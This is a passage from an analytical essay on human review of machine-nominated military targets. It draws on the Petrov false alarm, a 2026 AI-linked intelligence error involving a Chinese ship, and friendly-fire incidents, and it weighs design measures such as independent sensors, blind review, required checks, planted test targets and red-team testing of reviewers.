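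Other observers had not seen any missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launches, and Petrov told the BBC that a group of radar operators had registered no missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also mentions that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But if the satellites gave 30 minutes' notice and the radars 15, the radars would also have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. The value of the radar evidence therefore depends on when Petrov reached his decision, which he did not say in the BBC interview.

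No rule limited how long he could think, but he felt that every second mattered. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He did not know he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, because officers there seem to have been calling Petrov for more information. If so, his commanders had both the alarm and his opinion that it was false. In popular versions of the story, he kept the alarm from them.

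### An accident with no one behind it

High clouds above a missile base in Montana most likely caused the satellite's error by reflecting sunlight straight into its sensors, at a moment near the equinox when the sun, the base and the satellite lined up. No one had induced the error deliberately. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one of the two would always be free of reflections.

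Petrov's best argument, that a real American attack would involve more missiles, worked because the error was accidental. The reflection happened to look like only a few missiles, but an opponent who wanted to fake an American attack would have faked hundreds. An accidental error can also look like a large attack. On November 9, 1979, American missile crews received a false warning of a massive Soviet strike and prepared to launch, and counting the missiles would not have helped them recognize the error.

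Some invented numbers show how much the count of five missiles could have mattered. Suppose everything else Petrov saw made a real attack 50 times as likely as a fault. If half of all faults would show about five missiles, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin that way, the count multiplies the odds of a fault by 50, so a fault and an attack become equally likely. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50 and admitted he had never been certain. If the satellites had shown several hundred missiles, he would have had little reason to doubt the warning.

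Petrov thought that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. He was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders". "They were lucky it was me on shift that night", he said. If he was right, whether the bunker caught a false alarm depended on who was on duty. The army did little to encourage other officers to question an alarm. It reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in his logbook, and he believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for hardware the military had rushed into service.

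In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, Petrov said that "foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism". Podvig's description of Soviet procedure supports him. In peacetime the nuclear forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The country's leaders would first have had to agree on a preliminary command, and the General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An alarm like Petrov's could have started that sequence during a very tense autumn, but several other people would have had the chance to stop it. Soviet planners had also designed their forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so waiting was less dangerous for them than it is for a ship's crew with a missile on the way.

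### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed sources.

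Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard official report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

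It is not publicly known what made the officials look, and Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report does not explain how they discovered the error. They may have been following a routine used before any boarding, or one person may have had a doubt. They may have rechecked the manifest or telephoned the analyst. A routine would probably catch the next false report too, but a chance question might not. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

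The check that worked came only after the analyst and the people who planned an operation around the report had missed chances to question the chatbot's answer. The second use of AI probably made the error harder for the planners to catch, because a report in the usual format looks the same as one that has been vetted.

Keating calls the analyst's mistake a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but the published accounts don't establish that the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

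None of these accounts suggests that an opponent caused the error. If an opponent had forged the manifest, officials who checked it would have found that it supported the false report.

### Decoys and faked positions

It is hard to find public cases of military reviewers rejecting a decoy or spoofed position that a machine had nominated as a target. The analyst who spotted a disguised role-player in Talbert's hotel exercise found a real target that software had ranked too low, rather than rejecting a false one. Nobody counted the decoys that pilots recognized over Kosovo. Armies also have good reason to keep such successes secret, since explaining how they recognized a decoy would help the enemy make better ones.

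In one clear case, which did not involve a weapon, people exposed a faked position. In June 2021, false Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Whoever faked the broadcasts did not control the webcams, so the footage exposed the deception.

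### Errors without a machine's recommendation

People also misidentify targets when no machine is known to have proposed them. On March 2, 2026, just after 7 a.m. in Kuwait, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

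That wording could suggest missiles fired from the ground. But the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with an initial report who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three aircraft. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), an article for the defense publisher Janes, describes this claim as uncorroborated. If it is true, a fighter crew attacked three friendly aircraft and did not recognize the mistake in time to spare the second or the third. The mistake may not have been purely visual, since the fighter's radar and identification equipment could also have contributed.

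Three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said in June that they had caused the confusion. They claimed to have bombed a US Army camp in Kuwait with two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet in radio silence, after which a Kuwaiti fighter fired on the F-15Es. Iran has an obvious interest in having this story believed. The men also dated their raid to March 1, the second day of the war, which doesn't quite match the date of the shootdowns, though time zones may explain the difference. If their raid did cause the shootdowns, a real attack created the confusion without any false signal.

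Agreement among several people can mislead a commander too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have been accurate, but anyone who had heard about them would have expected to see the enemy, so the three reports were probably not independent. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine make the decision.

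People therefore still misidentify targets without a machine. Neither case provides an error rate, so they cannot show whether people do better or worse without a machine's nominations. But a reviewer who approves a false target might have made the same mistake alone, so the machine's advice is not always the cause.

### What the successes have in common

Petrov had evidence that did not come from the satellites. The crew of USS Sides, who judged in 1988 that Iran Air Flight 655 was no threat, had their own radar. The officials who stopped the boarding must have checked the report against other information, though nobody has disclosed what it was.

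The people who caught these false targets also all had some time. Petrov had only minutes, but no fixed deadline. A cargo ship moves slowly, and a boarding party can usually wait another hour while someone checks.

The officials and Petrov were also free to refuse. The officials could call off the operation without losing much, since the Navy could have followed the ship and boarded it later if the report had turned out to be true. Petrov's instructions told him what evidence to use but left the decision to him, and he chose to go against the readouts.

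The failures show why each condition matters. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado probably had time but had almost no independent evidence, and the operator who shot down Flight PS752 fired without waiting for any. But meeting the conditions is not always enough. The captain of USS Vincennes fired even though he had time, freedom to hold fire and access to correct data.

Petrov also expected hundreds of missiles and the alert showed five, whereas the Vincennes crew's expectations supported the mistaken label. The face recognition reviewers had no such expectations, but their only task was to look for differences, and they caught most of the algorithms' false matches. A reviewer with other duties needs something to prompt the check, and nobody has explained what prompted it in the case of the Chinese ship.

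### Why the famous cases are a poor sample

These successes do not give us a catch rate, because a refusal usually becomes famous only if it was right and the alternative would have been terrible. If a hundred officers rejected alerts that were as likely to be real as false, about fifty would be wrong, and nobody would cite those fifty as examples of good judgment. Petrov's decision deserves credit, but a military that made it a rule to reject alerts at his odds would refuse many real targets.

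Secrecy also distorts the sample. Petrov kept silent for ten years, and his story reached the press only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but says there is virtually no documentary evidence about accidents. The case of the Chinese ship became public because a few people talked to reporters. If an analyst sees in a photograph that a supposed tank is a haystack and deletes the entry, the news will probably never report it.

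Failures also go unreported, especially when nobody realizes the target was a decoy. Investigators examine the shootdown of an airliner or a friendly jet because the victims are known.

The bias can therefore make reviewers look either worse or better than they are. Suppose reviewers catch 600 of 1,000 false targets (60%) and approve the other 400. If the public learns of 1 in 100 catches and 1 in 20 failures, it hears about 6 catches and 20 failures, which suggests a catch rate of 23%. If most of the approved targets are decoys that nobody recognizes, the public might learn of only 1 of the 400 failures. With the same 6 catches, the apparent catch rate would then be 86%.

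## Which design measures make human review more effective?

The people known to have caught false targets had independent evidence, some time and the freedom to refuse. Militaries can try to give every reviewer those conditions rather than rely on individuals like Petrov. No published trial seems to have tested any of the measures below on trained reviewers facing an opponent's deceptions, so the case for each rests on related experiments, past failures and guesses about what an informed opponent would do.

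### A second sensor that measures something else

A second sensor helps most if it measures something different from the first, such as heat as well as shape, because a second camera would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Suppose 80% of decoys pass a camera check and 30% pass a separate thermal-sensor check. If the two results are unrelated, 24% pass both. An opponent who learns about the thermal check can put a heater in every decoy, and if 90% then pass it, 72% pass both. The opponent has to buy and fuel the heaters, so the second sensor still makes each deception more expensive. But a reviewer who takes the thermal image as proof will be more confident that a heated decoy is a real target than if they had seen only the camera image.

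To check a target, the defender has to send a drone or wait for a satellite, and crews tend to skip this step when they are short of time. A 1991 Navy training manual told Aegis crews that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty, and that if a contact didn't reply, they should send as many aircraft as possible to it. If time was short, they were to assume it was an enemy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the manual.

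Reviewers may also overlook a disagreement between sensors. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, used-car buyers changed their decisions only when the AI's two verdicts agreed. When two sensors disagree, software should therefore block approval until someone explains why.

### Judging before seeing the label

To reduce deference to the machine, a system can first show the reviewer the image without the machine's label or score. The reviewer records what the image shows, then sees the label, and a second analyst settles any disagreement.

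In one version of the meal-planning experiment that Holbrook and colleagues cite, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. The versions that reduced overreliance on the AI were less popular with participants.

Stopping reviewers from deferring to the system does little against a decoy that would fool most of them even without the system's influence. An opponent who knows that reviewers judge before seeing the system's output will therefore put more effort into decoys that look real to people.

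Even when the software's label is hidden, reviewers who see only nominated images will guess that the software found a target in each one. Mixing in images that the software did not nominate prevents this but adds work. Air-defense crews can seldom work with the label hidden, because it is a large part of what their screens show.

### Recording a specific check

Hurried reviewers skip the checks that take effort. A system can block approval until the reviewer enters something they could learn only by examining the evidence, such as the date of the latest image and what has changed since the previous one. A box marked "evidence reviewed" doesn't ensure that they examined it, because anyone can tick the box without looking.

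The strike on the school in Minab shows what such a form might require. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information. The form should therefore also require a search for earlier notes.

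Experience with surgical checklists suggests that the effects of such measures will vary. After eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist, the death rate following surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario did the same, the rate hardly changed. One plausible reason is that some staff filled in the list without doing the checks.

An opponent who learns which check the form requires can prepare for it, for example by driving a truck up to every decoy to leave tracks. The system could instead pick two checks at random from a list of ten. The opponent would then have to fake all ten to be sure of fooling the reviewer.

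### Planting known false targets

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag. Once the screener has responded, the machine reveals that the item was artificial. This technique, called threat image projection, exposes screeners to threats more often and measures how well each screener does.

Planting false targets could make reviewers less prone to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that seldom occur. The group that ran the 2005 experiment on this effect reported in 2007 that after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

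Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifts people's decision threshold (criterion, c) but hardly affects their ability to discriminate (sensitivity, d′). Planted false targets would therefore make reviewers more willing to reject targets, including real ones, but would probably do little to help them recognize a good decoy.

Planting false targets also adds work for reviewers. If 10 of a day's 1,000 nominations are false, planting 42 more raises the share of false ones to 5%. Raising it to half would take 980. But planting even 42 a day for a week would be enough to measure the reviewers' catch rate against planted targets to within about five percentage points.

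A system that plants false targets to test reviewers must stop any they approve from reaching a weapon, and a bug could kill people. In live air defense, a crew used to tests might mistake a real missile for a test. The method is therefore better suited to lists of planned strikes and to simulators. It also prepares reviewers only for tricks that the people who plant the targets have thought of, so it helps little against a new kind of decoy.

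### More than one chance to stop

Pause points give people a second chance after a mistake. A 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. On that scale, an operator in the loop is at level five, and one on the loop, who has a limited time to veto, is at level six.

The Army's Weapon Safe setting, which put Patriot at level five, replaced the launcher standby measure. Standby had failed because a single command both readied a launcher and let it fire. A pause should therefore end only with an order that plainly means "fire".

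Additional pauses help if each gives reviewers new evidence. Suppose half of all decoys get past each of three checks. If the checks are independent, one decoy in eight gets past all three. If all three reviewers read the same entry and make the same mistake, half of the decoys get through. A pause between shots can also limit the harm from an earlier error. If a single Kuwaiti fighter did shoot down all three American F-15Es in March 2026, a required second look after the first shootdown might have saved the other two aircraft.

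An opponent can disrupt the pause for human review by jamming the radio link that carries the reviewer's decision. If the weapon holds its fire when the link is jammed, the jamming protects the opponent's real missiles, but if it fires, it does so without human review. For planned strikes the weapon should hold its fire, since staff can usually try again. That rule may be too dangerous for a ship under missile attack.

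### Limits on targets per reviewer

Limiting how many targets each person reviews leaves time for every other check, but it mainly requires more staff. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 a day. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spent 20 minutes on every target, an average day would require 43 people working eight-hour shifts, and the first day's 1,000 targets would require 125.

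These are small numbers for a military with over 100,000 Maven users, up from about 50,000 in January, though presumably few of them are qualified to review targets. No experiment described here shows what the right limit is. A limit would also have done little to improve the 20-second reviews the Israeli officer described, since the officer seems to have had time for longer ones, so a limit has to come with a required check.

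An opponent can use up a daily review limit with decoys. If a team can review 340 nominations a day and 170 are decoys, only half its capacity is left for real targets. Commanders then need reserve reviewers or must accept a backlog. If they let the excess through unreviewed, the limit has made the opponent's job easier.

### Training against deception

After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators real control over engagements and developing much more expert crews. The Defense Science Board agreed, and wanted confusing training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that adding a few surprises to routine drills is not enough, because an unusual event becomes routine once instructors repeat it often enough. After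 about three uses with the same trainees, a scenario loses its value because they recognize it and start to game it. Trainees also need an expert to explain why each decision was right or wrong.

This takes time that the Army was not allowing. The report compares how long people prepared for similar jobs:

| Job | Preparation |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
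| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months, including time in a unit |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

It also cites an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. None of these figures shows that Israeli crews catch more false targets, and more hours of the same drills might achieve little.

The laboratory and the Army's air-defense school tried out better training on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley, whose team designed the training, called the results positive in Armed Forces Journal but did not report what share of errors the soldiers caught. The Army then let units acquire the extra equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to new jobs before they became experts. By 2011 the Pentagon's testing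 director had reported that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Training takes no time during an engagement, so it can help even the crews with the least time to decide. It can also make them too suspicious. Hawley and colleagues write that operators must keep a difficult balance between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust", and cite research suggesting that people manage imperfect automation better when they have been told how it fails. Specific warnings, such as "this radar can mistake a descending aircraft for a missile", are therefore more useful than a general instruction to be skeptical. An opponent can still invent a trick that the training didn't cover, but the habit of looking for a second source would still apply.

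### Displays that show trends and contrary evidence

After USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The program produced a prototype display for a ship's senior officers. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers could see a climb without comparing successive numbers. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and the assumptions each explanation required. On Vincennes, such a panel could have listed the steady climb and the civilian IFF replies as evidence against the theory that the aircraft was an attacking F-14.

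Navy researchers tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated coastal operations. With it, the teams asked fewer clarifying questions, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, but the last one concerns real threats and doesn't show how many false ones the officers would have rejected.

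The research also changed the Navy's view of training. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded after more than ten years that Aegis operators needed to practice adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

A trend display takes up screen space and some attention, but it probably saves time overall. An opponent can give a false track a realistic climb or dive, and the panel can list only the evidence the system has. Still, a false track has to stay consistent across every displayed measurement for as long as someone watches it, which is harder than sending one false IFF reply.

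### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Army and Navy run similar weapons differently, which allows a rough test of whether an organization's habits matter. The CSET study by Kahn and colleagues shows that the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have comparable settings, from manual identification of each track to automatic fire that a person can only stop.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
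| Usual practice | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills that taught trust in the system | Manuals that warned of equipment faults and stressed the crew's responsibility |
| Fatal error | Attacks on two friendly aircraft in 2003 | Attack on an airliner in 1988 |

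The CSET study concludes that neither approach prevents every fatal error. A month after it was published, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, which supports that conclusion. The study also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrongly identified track.

The comparison can't show which service makes fewer errors, because nobody has published how many false targets either one declined to fire on. The two services also face different threats, and ballistic missiles give Patriot crews a better reason to use automatic fire. Kahn and colleagues treat Vincennes as a case of people overriding a correct machine, although Aegis had not identified the type of aircraft. The case is better evidence that adding people to the identification process doesn't help much if they repeat one another's mistakes.

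### What changed in Maven after Minab

The newest organizational change addresses outdated records. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Keating likewise describes upgrades that make Maven recheck its intelligence before it recommends anything.

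These changes address the right failure, and checking again against a recent public map might well have revealed the school. Nobody has published how many errors the new version catches or how many real targets it wrongly flags.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If an analyst rejects a target because of a flag but nobody updates the record, the same error can return the next week or turn up in another system.

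Open sources are also easy to manipulate. An army could label its headquarters a clinic on a public map so that the resulting flag might protect it. Maven might also fail to flag a barracks that soldiers had quietly left if public sources showed no change. A reviewer who relies on the flags would then be more confident than without them. Detectors of unusual inputs carry the same risk.

### One suspected launcher, two reviews

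Suppose software finds a long plywood decoy under netting at the edge of a farm and nominates it as a mobile missile launcher, with a confidence score of 91%.

In a weak review process, an analyst opens a target's entry, sees a cropped picture under the label "launcher, 91%" and approves it after 40 seconds. A lawyer reads the civilian harm estimate, which is low because the farmhouse is 300 meters away. The commander sees two approvals and orders the strike. The record shows that three people reviewed the target, but only the analyst looked at the picture, and only after reading the label.

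In a stronger process, the analyst first sees the image without a label, in a batch that includes empty farmyards and planted decoys, and writes "long vehicle, possibly a launcher". The label then appears, and the form requires a comparison with an image from three days earlier, when the object was not there. Something must have brought it, but no tracks lead to it, and the display lists this as evidence against a launcher. The analyst pauses the nomination and requests a drone with a thermal camera, which shows nobody coming near the object all night.

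These invented figures illustrate how strong this evidence is. If three in four such nominations are real, the odds that a launcher is real start at 3 to 1. If 10% of real launchers and 90% of decoys lack tracks, missing tracks divide the odds by nine. If 20% of real launchers and 80% of decoys get no visitors overnight, a night without visitors divides the odds by a further four. The odds are then 1 to 12, or about an 8% chance that the launcher is real.

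An opponent who knows the review process will leave vehicle tracks near the decoy and send soldiers to visit it. A reviewer who doesn't suspect this would count both signs as evidence of a real target, multiply the odds, and reach 108 to 1. A stronger process can therefore make the reviewer more confident in a mistake. But the opponent now needs a truck and a few soldiers for every decoy, every night, and those soldiers may give themselves away.

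### The price in delay and refused targets

Commanders can object that these measures slow their fire and make reviewers refuse real targets, and for some targets they are right. The table, whose figures are also invented, follows 100 nominations, of which 70 are real targets and 30 are decoys. The weak process catches 6 decoys and refuses 1 real target. The strong process catches 21 decoys and refuses 7 real targets, and it takes long enough for a fifth of the remaining mobile launchers to drive away.

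| Process | Decoys attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 24 | 69 |
| Strong, mobile launchers | 9 | 50 |
| Strong, fixed sites | 9 | 63 |

Against mobile launchers, the strong process saves 15 munitions compared with the weak process but lets 19 more launchers survive. A commander might reasonably prefer the weak process if striking a decoy only wastes a munition, but not if some of the false targets are farm trucks with people in them. If a drone kept watching during the review, fewer launchers would survive because the attacker could follow those that moved.

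Delaying a strike does the least harm when the target is a fixed site, such as the Minab school, because the site stays in place and reviewers can reconsider it after refusing it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that Admiral Brad Cooper told officials by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If so, US forces still had time when few targets remained, and spending a few more hours on each fixed site would probably have hindered them little.

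Air-defense crews have much less time for review. A crew with 60 seconds can look at a trend and call another radar unit, but a crew with eight seconds can use only what others prepared beforehand: its training, a clear display and limits on what the weapon may treat as hostile.

### Testing reviewers with a red team

To find out whether its review process works, a military has to try to deceive its reviewers. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Inspecting targets after strikes is necessary, but inspectors will miss any decoy they can't recognize from its wreckage. In a test, the organizers know which targets are false, so they can tell which ones the reviewers missed.

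The red team, which plays the opponent, should know how the software works and which checks the reviewers make. It chooses the deceptions, builds at least some of them as physical objects and records which ones the software nominates as targets. Ordinary crews then review the nominations at their usual pace, alongside their other usual duties, without knowing which are false. The organizers count how many false targets the crews reject and how many real ones they reject by mistake. Randomly assigning crews to the old process or a new one would show whether a measure helps.

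Small tests produce imprecise estimates. If crews catch 24 of 30 deceptions, the measured catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. If they catch 240 of 300, the range narrows to between 75% and 84%. Both ranges apply only to the kinds of deception tested.

Realistic tests also take a lot of crew time because false targets should be rare. If they make up 1% of nominations, crews have to review 3,000 nominations to see 30 deceptions, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. Based on Caruso and colleagues' finding, organizers could reduce this time by measuring d′ in a short test with many false targets, then using a longer test with few of them to see how far the crews' criterion shifts toward approval.

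The red team should then study which deceptions the crews caught, improve those deceptions and run the test again. The second round's catch rate is a better guide than the first round's to how crews would perform in war, because a real opponent would also learn from its failures.
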